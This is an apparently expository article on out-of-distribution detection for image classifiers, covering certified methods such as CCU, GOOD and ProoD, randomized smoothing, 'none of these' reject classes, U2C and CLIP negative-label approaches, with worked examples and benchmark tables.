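If θ is larger than σ, the second bracket is positive, so as d grows the ratio shrinks to zero and the model's prediction approaches uniform. If θ were smaller, the ratio would grow without limit, p(in|x) would approach 1, and the model's prediction would approach the trained network's overconfident one. Training can violate this constraint, so after every step Meinke and Hein widen any outlier curve that is less than twice as wide as the widest in-distribution curve.

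The kitchen scale that labelled a melon a grapefruit shows the effect. Suppose the in-distribution estimate has two equal curves, centred at 100 and 300 grams, each with a width of 30 grams. The outlier estimate has one curve, centred at 200 grams with a width of 400 grams, and λ is 1.

| On the scale | Trained confidence | p(in\|x) | Mixture's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g, a typical grapefruit | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
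| 250 g, a small grapefruit | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0 g, nothing at all | 0.9997 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 g, a melon | 0.99999999999999 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.50 |

The proof for the full model starts by removing the trained network from the problem. No trained probability exceeds 1, so replacing it with 1 can only raise the mixture's output. Writing r for p(x|in) / (λ p(x|out)), this gives

p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) × (1 + Kr) / (1 + r)

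The last fraction equals 1 + (K − 1)r/(1 + r), which is at most 1 + (K − 1)r. The key inequality follows:

p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) × [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) × p(x|in)/p(x|out)]

Nothing about the network remains on the right-hand side, so the bound holds even for a ReLU network whose own confidence is heading to 1. What is left is to show that the density ratio becomes small. To keep every class probability below (1 + ε)/K, the second term in the square brackets must be at most ε. With one curve of each kind and a shared centre, that happens once

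d ≥ θ × √[(2/δ) × ln((K − 1)α / (ελβ))], where δ = θ²/σ² − 1

When there are many curves, Meinke and Hein use the triangle inequality to relate the distances from different centres, which adds terms for the gaps between the centres and between a centre and the nearest training example. Their printed formula lacks the factor of 2 under the root that the steps of their proof produce, so the required distance is somewhat longer than printed. The limit of 1/K still holds. Since λ appears only inside a logarithm, the assumed outlier rate has little effect on the distance.

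A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose there is one curve of each kind and the outlier curve is twice as wide. By a rough calculation, examples drawn from the in-distribution curve typically lie about 55σ from the centre, and the two densities are equal at about 75σ. Near that boundary, moving outward by a tenth of σ divides the odds of being in-distribution by nearly 300. The weight p(in|x) therefore falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a few tenths of σ, and an outlier inside the boundary gets the trained prediction nearly unchanged.

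### Low confidence throughout a region

Researchers usually test detection one image at a time, which leaves open what happens at the images in between. Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence over a whole ball, the set of all inputs within distance R of a chosen input x₀. Any point in the ball can be at most R closer to an in-distribution centre than x₀ is, and at most R further from an outlier centre. Putting both extremes into the density ratio gives

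b = Σ α_k exp(−max{d(x₀, μ_k) − R, 0}² / 2σ_k²) / Σ β_l exp(−(d(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / 2θ_l²)

and the confidence everywhere in the ball is at most (1/K)(1 + Kb/λ)/(1 + b/λ).

Because b rises steadily with R, a simple search finds the largest ball for which b stays within a chosen limit. In the kitchen-scale example, a ball centred on the 1,000-gram melon with a confidence limit of 0.55 gives a certified range of 434 to 1,566 grams. The true confidence stays below 0.55 down to about 387 grams. The bound is cautious because it is calculated as if one point could be both as close as possible to every in-distribution centre and as far as possible from every outlier centre, and no single point is both.

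Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other methods. They generated 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched each ball for the image that produced the highest confidence in each model. The search used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises confidence and moves it back whenever it leaves the ball. Each search ran for 500 steps and restarted from 50 random points. It succeeded if it found an image on which the model's confidence was higher than its median on real test images.

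The search succeeded in all 200 balls against both Outlier Exposure and an ensemble of five networks, for each of the five image datasets used in training. It never succeeded against CCU, as the proof guarantees. The closest competitor was ACET, a method from Hein and colleagues that runs a similar attack during training and lowers confidence on whatever the attack finds. The search succeeded against ACET in 0% of balls for CIFAR-10, 3.5% for CIFAR-100 and 3% for house numbers. ACET's resistance depended heavily on the training setup. A version trained around noise images, with a cap on the change to each pixel, failed in 64.5%, 96.5% and 95.5% of balls for the same three datasets.

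This test favored CCU because it used regions chosen because CCU could certify them. The other models' failures still count, since the balls were large but none contained a training or test image. However, CCU also gave a confidence below 11% to 529 of the 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images. If every ball contained a point at the 11% limit, the AUC for separating the test images from those points would be 94.71%, rather than the 100% that Meinke and Hein measured.

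On ordinary outliers, with no attack, CCU and Outlier Exposure were nearly level:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 models: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 models: CCU | CIFAR-100 models: Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100 models: CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 95.3% | 94.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| House numbers | 98.8% | 98.2% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Classrooms | 98.6% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Smoothed noise | 97.3% | 97.0% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
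| Uniform noise | 98.8% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

CCU's clearest gain is on noise, and it does slightly worse on the near outliers in the top row. Meinke and colleagues later left CCU out of their comparisons because it had improved on Outlier Exposure only for very distant outliers.

### Small changes to near outliers

An attacker can also start from ordinary images instead of noise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, changed each pixel value in such outlier images by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These hardly visible changes cut the AUC of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 92.4% to 11.0%, and that of CCU from 93.0% to 23.3%.

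CCU's certificates don't help here because they use a different distance. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.55, and CCU's distance is much larger in directions where training images hardly vary. A ball big enough to cover every permitted change is too big for a useful certificate. Even around uniform noise, the resulting upper limits on confidence were higher than CCU's confidence on any real test image.

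Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every pixel value and calculates a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. To get a unit's highest possible value, it multiplies positive weights by the upper ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the lower ends. For the lowest value it does the reverse. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.29 and 0.31. Its highest value is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and its lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

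These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide because the method ignores how units' values depend on each other. If two units both copy a, their difference is always zero, yet subtracting one range from the other gives −0.02 to 0.02. This excess width builds up with depth, so the method works best on shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), applies it to the classifier itself. GOOD bounds the differences between all pairs of logits, converts these bounds into an upper limit on confidence, and lowers that limit on surrogate outliers. For example, with one GOOD model, provably no permitted change to a particular photograph of a chimpanzee can raise the model's confidence in any CIFAR-10 class above 22.7%.

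GOOD worked very well on house numbers, which look unlike most other images. The classifier kept an accuracy of 96.3%, and its guaranteed AUC, calculated by giving each outlier the highest confidence the bounds allow, was at least 97% against all the outliers in the main tests. CIFAR-10 was harder because some surrogate images showed cats, trucks and other known classes, so forcing low confidence around all the surrogates also lowered confidence on real test images. The ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 fell to 70.0%. Applying the worst-case penalty to only the easiest 80% of surrogates raised the ordinary AUC to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

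### ProoD: certify one number

ProoD combines GOOD's method with CCU's structure. A network with a single output, called the discriminator, supplies p(in|x), and a separate network of any design supplies the trained prediction. The limit that p(in|x) places on the mixture's confidence then becomes

max p(y|x′) ≤ ((K − 1)/K) × max p(in|x′) + 1/K

where both maxima run over all the permitted changes x′ to an image x. Only the discriminator needs certifying, and it has only one output to bound, while GOOD has to bound about K² differences between logits. The classifier can therefore be as deep as its designers like.

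The discriminator has five layers, not counting pooling, and its logit g(x) gives p(in|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). The training loss uses g at the image itself for a real image, but for a surrogate outlier it uses an upper bound on g over nearby images, computed with interval bound propagation. Meinke and colleagues treat the two differently because they want the discriminator to keep recognizing outliers under attack, but do not try to protect real images from changes that make them look unfamiliar.

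One further constraint handles inputs far from the data. Meinke and colleagues force every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative by writing it as −e^h and training h. The argument then takes four steps:

- Along the line βx, as β grows, the discriminator eventually stays in one region where it is affine. The units in its last hidden layer there equal βUx + c, for a fixed matrix U and vector c.
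- ReLU units are never negative, so no entry of Ux can be negative. Otherwise that unit would fall below zero for a large enough β.
- If Ux is not zero, at least one unit grows without limit. All the last weights are negative, so g(βx) falls to minus infinity.
- p(in|βx) therefore tends to 0, and the mixture's output tends to 1/K for every class.

The exception is a direction in which none of these hidden units changes. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by maximizing g on spheres of radius 100 and then 1,000. In all 100 directions they found, p(in|x) still fell to zero further out.

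Meinke and colleagues train the classifier last, in a step they call semi-joint training. They freeze the discriminator, add the prior shift Δ to its logit, and train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss on the output of the whole mixture. Training the two parts separately gives similar ordinary results but weaker guarantees. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, the guaranteed AUC against flowers was 50.1% with separate training and 57.5% with semi-joint training. Separate training can still add some protection to a classifier already in service without retraining it.

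The shift weakens the guarantee. Suppose the discriminator's logit provably stays below −2 around some outlier. With ten classes, the mixture's confidence there is at most 0.21. After ProoD's CIFAR-10 shift of 3, the logit can reach 1 and the limit rises to 0.76. Assuming that outliers are rare, as they probably are in use, therefore gives up much of the certificate's protection.

### Good ranking, weak guarantees

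Meinke and colleagues obtained these results in tests that allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.01. They retrained the 80% version of GOOD on the same surrogates as the other models.

| Known classes | Outliers | Model | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
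| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 77.3% | 77.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | Outlier Exposure | 97.1% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

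ProoD matches the accuracy of Outlier Exposure and comes close to its ordinary AUC. GOOD's guarantee against CIFAR-100 images was slightly better than ProoD's, at 47.1%, but GOOD lost more than seven points of accuracy. GOOD also failed to scale to CIFAR-100, where Meinke and colleagues could not train a model that got even 25% of the known classes right.

The zeros for Outlier Exposure mean only that nobody has a useful bound for it, but attacks do succeed in practice. The strongest lowered its AUC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to 0.9%. They lowered ProoD's only to 46.8%, and its certified minimum is 46.1%. The true worst case lies between those figures, so better verification could raise the guarantee by at most 0.7 percentage points.

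An AUC of 46% under attack is much better than 0.9%, but it is still too low for a working detector. If an attacker can adjust every outlier, the outlier would score at least as high as the real image in more than half of all random pairs of the two.

The FPR95 figures are worse. For CIFAR-10 models and unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the figure is 48.0% with ProoD and 52.2% with Outlier Exposure. When the images are altered within the permitted limits, ProoD guarantees only that the figure is at most 99.9%, and actual attacks raised it to 99.7%. For house numbers and for flowers, the guaranteed bound and the rate under attack were both 100%. The certificate is therefore practically useless for rejecting outliers at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues say that no method they knew of could give useful bounds on this rate.

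In ProoD, the discriminator's estimate of p(in|x) is too inaccurate to be much use on its own as a measure of how familiar an input is. Used alone, the discriminator separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of only 62.9%. The one trained on CIFAR-100 scored 56.1% against CIFAR-10 and 29.6% against smoothed noise, which is far worse than chance. ProoD still detects unaltered outliers well because its classifier, trained much like Outlier Exposure, already gives near-uniform predictions on them. The discriminator mainly caps confidence when an attack has fooled the classifier.

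### What the certificates cover

CCU guarantees near-uniform predictions beyond a computable distance from its training data, and low confidence inside any ball where b is small. For any image, ProoD can compute an upper bound on its confidence under all permitted changes to that image. It also guarantees that confidence approaches 1/K as an input moves away from the origin along any line on which Ux is not zero.

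None of these results guarantees that the model will recognize a novel input. ProoD's limit for an image may be high, in which case the certificate is valid but useless. On the kitchen scale, a 300-gram mango gets a confidence of 0.92 as a grapefruit. A theorem about weights far from the training data cannot rule that out, because the training data includes fruit of about the same weight. Experiments have found that GOOD's and ProoD's limits are often low on kinds of outlier absent from training, but they could be high on the next kind.

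A stronger guarantee requires assumptions about the outliers. *VOLTA* (2026) proves that the AUC approaches 100% for a classifier that compares each input with a learned prototype for every class. The proof assumes that outliers stay well away from all the prototypes, so the result doesn't cover the difficult outliers near them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) concludes that detection may not be uniformly learnable, meaning that no fixed amount of training data may be enough for every pair of sources. It is often learnable in a weaker sense, where the amount of data needed depends on the sources.

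### Certified detection since ProoD

The CCU, GOOD and ProoD experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small image classifiers. Meinke and colleagues tried ten designs for ProoD's discriminator and found no link between its size and the strength of the guarantee. Later work has mostly used randomized smoothing instead, which needs no access to a network's layers.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the classifier's answers. If the leading class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn the result. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the certified radius in its best-performing form as

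(s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, A is a lower bound on the average score of the leading class, and B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. With s = 0.25, A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each pixel value by about 0.006. Because A and B are estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds with high probability rather than with the certainty of interval bounds.

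*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to outlier detection. Most classifiers handle noisy images badly, so the method cleans each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. This certifies detection for any architecture without further training. Averaged over the paper's detection measures, the method improved on earlier approaches by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

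Much of the certified smoothing work of 2025 and 2026 aims to guarantee that a classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to its input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter certificates by accounting for how quickly a classifier's output can change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing scales to larger datasets and models better than exact verification. It uses checks that need little compute to reduce the number of full certificates, while limiting how often these checks accept an input whose label an attacker could change. Neither result limits confidence on outliers. A classifier that labels a tractor "truck" with 0.95 confidence would pass this kind of test if it kept doing so under every small change to the image.

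Researchers now also use the word "certificate" for scores that have no proven guarantee. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), the certificate is a likelihood from a diffusion model, used to flag inputs on which a scientific prediction model is likely to be badly wrong. The paper supports it with measured AUCs.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, May 2026) presents another empirical method, ROSS, which starts from any existing detection score, such as the classifier's confidence. ROSS calculates the score for 25 noisy copies of the input and takes the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. It then adds a bonus if the scores vary little from copy to copy, on the theory that scores are steadier around familiar inputs. Some distant outliers also have steady scores, so an input can receive the bonus only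 if its median exceeds the level that 95% of real images reach.

With the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier as the starting score, an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03) reduced the average AUC to 3.8%. ROSS raised it to 52.7%. The amount of noise controls how much ordinary performance this costs, as these figures for a score related to entropy show:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUC without an attack | AUC under the 8/255 attack |
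|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

At the middle setting, which Stoica and colleagues recommend, the FPR95 under attack is still 88%. Like ProoD, the method is weak at a fixed threshold, although this attack allows changes about three times as large.

Stoica and colleagues aimed their main attacks at the underlying score. They also tried an attack designed for ROSS and found it weaker. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack. Two earlier defences, ATOM and ACET, had near-perfect reported AUCs against changes of 8/255. When Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 version of ATOM with better-adapted methods and changes of only 0.01, its AUC against CIFAR-100 fell from 93.7% to 14.4%.

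## The case for a separate "none of these" answer

CCU and ProoD can keep a classifier's confidence on some outliers close to 1/K. But if an input belongs to none of the K classes, the correct probability for each is 0, so even a uniform prediction gives every class too much probability.

### Zero or 1/K

The size of the error depends on the number of classes, K. With 1,000 classes, a uniform prediction gives each one 0.001, which is 0 for most purposes. With two classes, each gets 0.5. On the kitchen scale, the mixture model's confidence that a melon was a grapefruit was 0.50, and it would be wrong about every melon. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) takes the actual probability of any known class on an outlier to be zero, so all of the classifier's confidence in such a class counts as calibration error.

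Recalibration can't remove this error. Suppose the scale gives a confidence of 0.5 to 100 fruits that weigh 200 grams and could be either kind, and also to 100 melons. It is right about half of the first group and none of the second, or 25% overall. Recalibrating the confidence to 0.25 would match the overall accuracy, but it would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

One reply is that some systems have to name a known class. A sorting machine with two chutes must send the melon down one of them, and equal probabilities correctly express that neither chute has a better claim. Another reply is that a system can treat low confidence as a refusal. If a rule sends every prediction below 0.8 to a person, 0.5 and 0 have the same effect. (The best threshold depends on what mistakes and refusals cost.)

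These replies work as long as all refusals should lead to the same action, but different refusals often call for different actions. If the scale can't distinguish whether a fruit is a lemon or a grapefruit, checking its colour will settle it. If the fruit is a melon, more evidence favouring one of those classes over the other won't help, and someone has to take it off the machine.

### A class for everything else

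The obvious remedy is to add an output, class K+1, for inputs that belong to no known class. Designers label the surrogate outliers "none of these" and train the network with the ordinary log loss, treating this label like any other class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the best possible output of such a classifier. An input x of known class k arrives with density p(in) × p(x|in) × p(k|x, in), and an outlier arrives with density p(out) × p(x|out). Dividing each by the total density of x gives the probabilities

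- p(in|x) × p(k|x, in) for each known class k, and
- p(out|x) = 1 − p(in|x) for "none of these".

The known classes together get probability p(in|x), divided in proportion to the trained prediction. Because log loss is strictly proper, no other output has a lower expected loss.

This output contains the same two ingredients as the mixture model. Write q_k for the probability of known class k and q_none for that of the extra class. The mixture's probability for class k is then

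m_k = p(in|x) × p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) × 1/K = q_k + q_none/K

The mixture is therefore the K+1-class output with the probability of "none of these" shared equally among the known classes. One can sample from the mixture by drawing an answer from the K+1-class output and replacing any "none of these" with a known class chosen uniformly at random. This suits the sorting machine, which has no third chute for "none of these".

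For the image with a trained confidence of 0.97 in "truck" and p(in|x) of 0.2, the two outputs are:

| | Truck | Each of the other nine classes | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| K+1-class output | 0.194 | 0.0007 | 0.8 |
| Mixture | 0.274 | 0.0807 | – |

### What the sharing hides

The second row can be computed from the first, but not the reverse. Given only the mixture, the probability t of "none of these" could be anything from 0 to K times the smallest mixture probability, because subtracting t/K from every class leaves a valid K+1-class output as long as nothing becomes negative.

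In the example, that range runs from 0, for a familiar but ambiguous image, to 0.807, for a clear truck that is probably an outlier. The mixture preserves the differences between the known classes but loses exactly one number, the share of the doubt that comes from novelty rather than from ambiguity between known classes.

Leaving out a separate "none of these" answer loses little when the mixture is confident. If the smallest of ten probabilities is 0.001, the probability of an outlier can't exceed 0.01. The omission becomes a problem when confidence is low, because that is when users most need to know why it is low.

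The missing p(in|x) also matters when the outlier rate changes. If the rate falls from 50% to 1%, correcting the K+1-class output for the change raises the probability of "truck" from 0.194 to 0.93. Correcting the mixture's 0.274 in the same way requires p(in|x), because 0.274 could also come from a familiar but ambiguous image, for which the confidence should not change.

The two formats also rank inputs differently. Take ten classes, one image that is clear but possibly unfamiliar, and another that is familiar but unclear:

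| Score | p(in\|x) = 0.5, trained confidence 0.9 | p(in\|x) = 0.9, trained confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the known classes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Largest known-class probability | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mixture's confidence | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The total is p(in|x), and Bitterwolf and colleagues show that it is the best score for detecting outliers if the outliers encountered in use come from the same source as the surrogates. When they don't, the other two scores have the advantage of relying partly on the trained prediction, which doesn't depend on the surrogates, and the mixture's confidence relies on it most. In practice, classifiers with an extra class detected outliers about as well as the other methods that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared.

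### Which class wins far from the data

Another argument for the extra class is that training a network to give uniform outputs on outliers close to the data may not make its outputs uniform further away. Lee and colleagues trained networks this way in the hope that it would, but Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this is unlikely to work in a ReLU network.

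Hein and colleagues proved that confidence far from the data tends to 1 unless logits tie for the highest growth rate, and that the output can approach uniform only if all K logits tie. Training on outliers near the data does not enforce a tie in the outermost regions. An extra "none of these" class removes the need for one. If its logit grows fastest, confidence that the input belongs to no known class tends to 1. A clear lead in growth rate also survives small changes to the weights, which can easily break an exact tie.

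In the kitchen scale example, let the logit for grapefruit be (weight − 200)/50 and the logit for lemon be its negative, which keeps the gap between them the same as before. Add a third logit for "none of these", equal to |weight − 200|/5 − 25. A network can build this V-shaped function from two ReLU units. The probability of "none of these" is 0.001 for a 300-gram grapefruit, 0.88 for a 350-gram fruit, and almost exactly 1 for the melon and for the empty scale.

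Vernekar and colleagues tested the idea on two round clusters of points in a plane, centred 20 units apart. They counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier and tested the networks on outliers from a square 100 units wide. When the training outliers lay close to the clusters, the network trained towards uniform outputs was highly confident on many distant test points. The network with a reject class assigned the distant points to that class. Other network sizes gave similar results. So did sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, although fewer points got high confidence with them.

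When Vernekar and colleagues instead drew the training outliers from the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. The extra class did better only when the outliers left most of the space empty. Outliers normally do so when inputs have thousands of dimensions, but this experiment had only two. Vernekar and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that training will give the extra class the highest probability everywhere.

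How well a "none of these" answer works depends largely on whether the surrogate outliers surround the data. If all the training outliers on the kitchen scale weighed more than 400 grams, nothing in training would raise the logit for "none of these" on an empty scale. Lee and colleagues used a second network to generate outliers around the data, which seemed to work in a two-dimensional demonstration. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers near the clusters, so it could guide the generator to them. Without that earlier training, the generated points lay near the clusters but covered only part of their edges. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that such gaps may explain why Lee and colleagues got worse results with a reject class than with uniform targets.

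This argument applies to classifiers that rely on training alone to produce uniform outputs. CCU also uses density estimates, which guarantee that its output approaches uniform far from the data. The same estimates could supply the probability of a "none of these" class with an equally strong guarantee.

### Blending the two kinds of doubt

Many systems already have a "none of these" answer, which they give when a separate score of how unfamiliar the input is exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, they report the ordinary prediction. Designers commonly set the threshold to reject the highest-scoring 5% of a held-out set of familiar inputs.

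Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this recipe "reject or classify" and make three criticisms of it:

- The two kinds of doubt don't interact. The system can reject an input that would be easy to classify, or insist on classifying an outlier about which the classifier itself is unsure.
- The probability of "none of these" is always 0 or 1. Whenever the switch is wrong, the true answer has a probability of 0 and the log loss is infinite. On familiar inputs this is bound to happen, because the threshold rejects about 5% of them by design.
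- The unfamiliarity score and the logits have different units, and the recipe has no step that puts them on a common scale.

Unified Uncertainty Calibration (U2C) instead turns the unfamiliarity score into one more logit. It uses the same held-out images and threshold, and relabels the least familiar 5% of the images as "none of these". It then fits a curve that converts the score into a logit by minimizing log loss on the relabelled set. It appends this logit to the K ordinary ones and applies softmax to all K+1. The system rejects an input when the extra logit is the largest.

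With a separate "none of these" class, a classifier's output can represent an input as both ambiguous and novel, in any proportion. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give examples with two known classes, listing the extra class third. An output of (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) describes a familiar but ambiguous input, and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) describes a novel one. Splitting the third number equally between the known classes, as the mixture does, turns these into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.45), which are both close to even.

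Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared U2C with the switch on a standard image classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for an unfamiliarity score based on the distance to the most similar known images. An error on an outlier means naming a known class.

| Images | Error: switch | Error: U2C | Calibration error: switch | Calibration error: U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
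| Artistic renditions of known classes | 81.4% | 82.1% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| Near outliers (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| Near outliers (SSB-Hard) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Textures | 10.5% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

Blending helps on every kind of outlier in the table and doesn't increase the error on familiar photographs. It does slightly worse on artistic renditions, which look unusual but belong to known classes. The gains are small compared with the remaining errors, and the choice of unfamiliarity score matters much more. With a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the nearest class average, the switch has an error of only 30.8% on NINCO, and U2C lowers it by another 0.4 points. But with that score, the switch's error on familiar photographs rises to 34.1%.

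U2C is convenient because it needs no outliers for training. Instead, it relabels unfamiliar images from the known classes as stand-ins for outliers, so its probability of "none of these" is not p(out|x) for any particular source of outliers. U2C can also reject a moderately unfamiliar image because all its ordinary logits are low, so an answer meant to indicate novelty also partly reflects ambiguity.

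### Thousands of names for "none of these"

Models that connect images with text allow another version of the extra class. CLIP, a widely used example, learned from 400 million captioned images to turn matching pictures and text into vectors that point in similar directions. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of the class names, so designers can add a class by typing its name, without further training.

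Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, used this to replace the single extra class with thousands of named ones. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 whose vectors are furthest from the known class names. These are the negative labels. The score of an image is

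S(x) = Σ_known e^(c/τ) / (Σ_known e^(c/τ) + Σ_negative e^(c/τ))

where c is the cosine similarity between the image and a label, which is higher the better they match. The temperature τ is 0.01, so an increase of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a label's term by e, or about 2.7.

This is a softmax over the known and negative labels together, and S(x) is the total probability of the known ones. To see that it plays the role of p(in|x), write A for the sum over known labels and B for the sum over negative ones. The probability of known class k in the combined list is

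e^(c_k/τ) / (A + B) = [A / (A + B)] × [e^(c_k/τ) / A]

The first factor is S(x), and the second is the ordinary prediction over the K known classes. Their product has the form p(in|x) × p(k|x, in), as in a K+1-class classifier. The negative labels together get 1 − S(x), the probability of "none of these". A tractor might have a similarity of 0.25 to "truck" and 0.29 to the negative label "tractor". If these were the only two labels, S(x) would be 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02.

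But S(x) is not a calibrated estimate of p(in|x), because it depends on how many negative labels are on the list. Suppose a photograph of a truck has a similarity of 0.28 to "truck" and 0.19 to each of 10,000 negative labels. Each negative label has about 1/8,100 the weight of "truck", but together they outweigh it, so S(x) is 0.45. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet photographs that a NegLabel-type score rejects for this reason. Such a score rejects others because they match a single negative label too well. One photograph of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops".

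Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the words into 100 groups, calculating a score with each group and averaging the scores. In the example, each group has 100 words, and S(x) rises from 0.45 to 0.99 for the same photograph. The number of words per group acts like an assumed outlier rate, although nobody chose it for that purpose. S(x) can still rank images well, but it needs calibration before its value can serve as the weight in a mixture.

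A longer list also isn't always better. On ImageNet, with four standard collections of outliers, NegLabel's average FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 negative labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. As the list grows, it has to include words closer to the known classes. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the whole vocabulary as a mixture of words related to the known classes and words unrelated to them. They estimate the related words' contribution and subtract it from the negative sum.

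Other successors change where the negative labels come from. InterNeg (Xu and colleagues) chooses words by their distance from sample images of the known classes instead of from the class names. While in use, it also turns images it confidently rejects into new negative labels. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does the same but keeps the new labels away from the known classes, because some rejected images actually belong to those classes. Its experiments also show the effect of list length. Adding the learned labels to one long sum gave an FPR95 of 44.3% on the four standard collections. Averaging over groups lowered it to 24.0%, and the full method reached 6.7%.

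The table compares these methods, all using the same version of CLIP with ImageNet as the known classes:

| Method | FPR95 on the four standard collections | FPR95 on near outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Known labels only (MCM) | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| InterNeg | 14.0% | 65.4% |
| TINS | 6.7% | 57.9% |

Progress on the standard collections has been fast, but the best method in the table still accepts more than half of the near outliers. This is partly because NegLabel picks the words furthest from the known classes, which are the least likely to name something that resembles a known class.

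*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a test set that Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) published in September, shows how much the words matter. It consists of 655 photographs that the creators of ImageNet had filed under one of its 1,000 classes by mistake. For example, one labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that is not among the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight image-and-text models different lists of negative labels and averaged the results:

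| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best score for each model) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 distant words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

The last row shows that these models can usually tell the barb from the ray when both names are on the list, but the method isn't usable in practice because nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. Adding the WordNet words to the close relatives left the average almost unchanged, at 58.8%.

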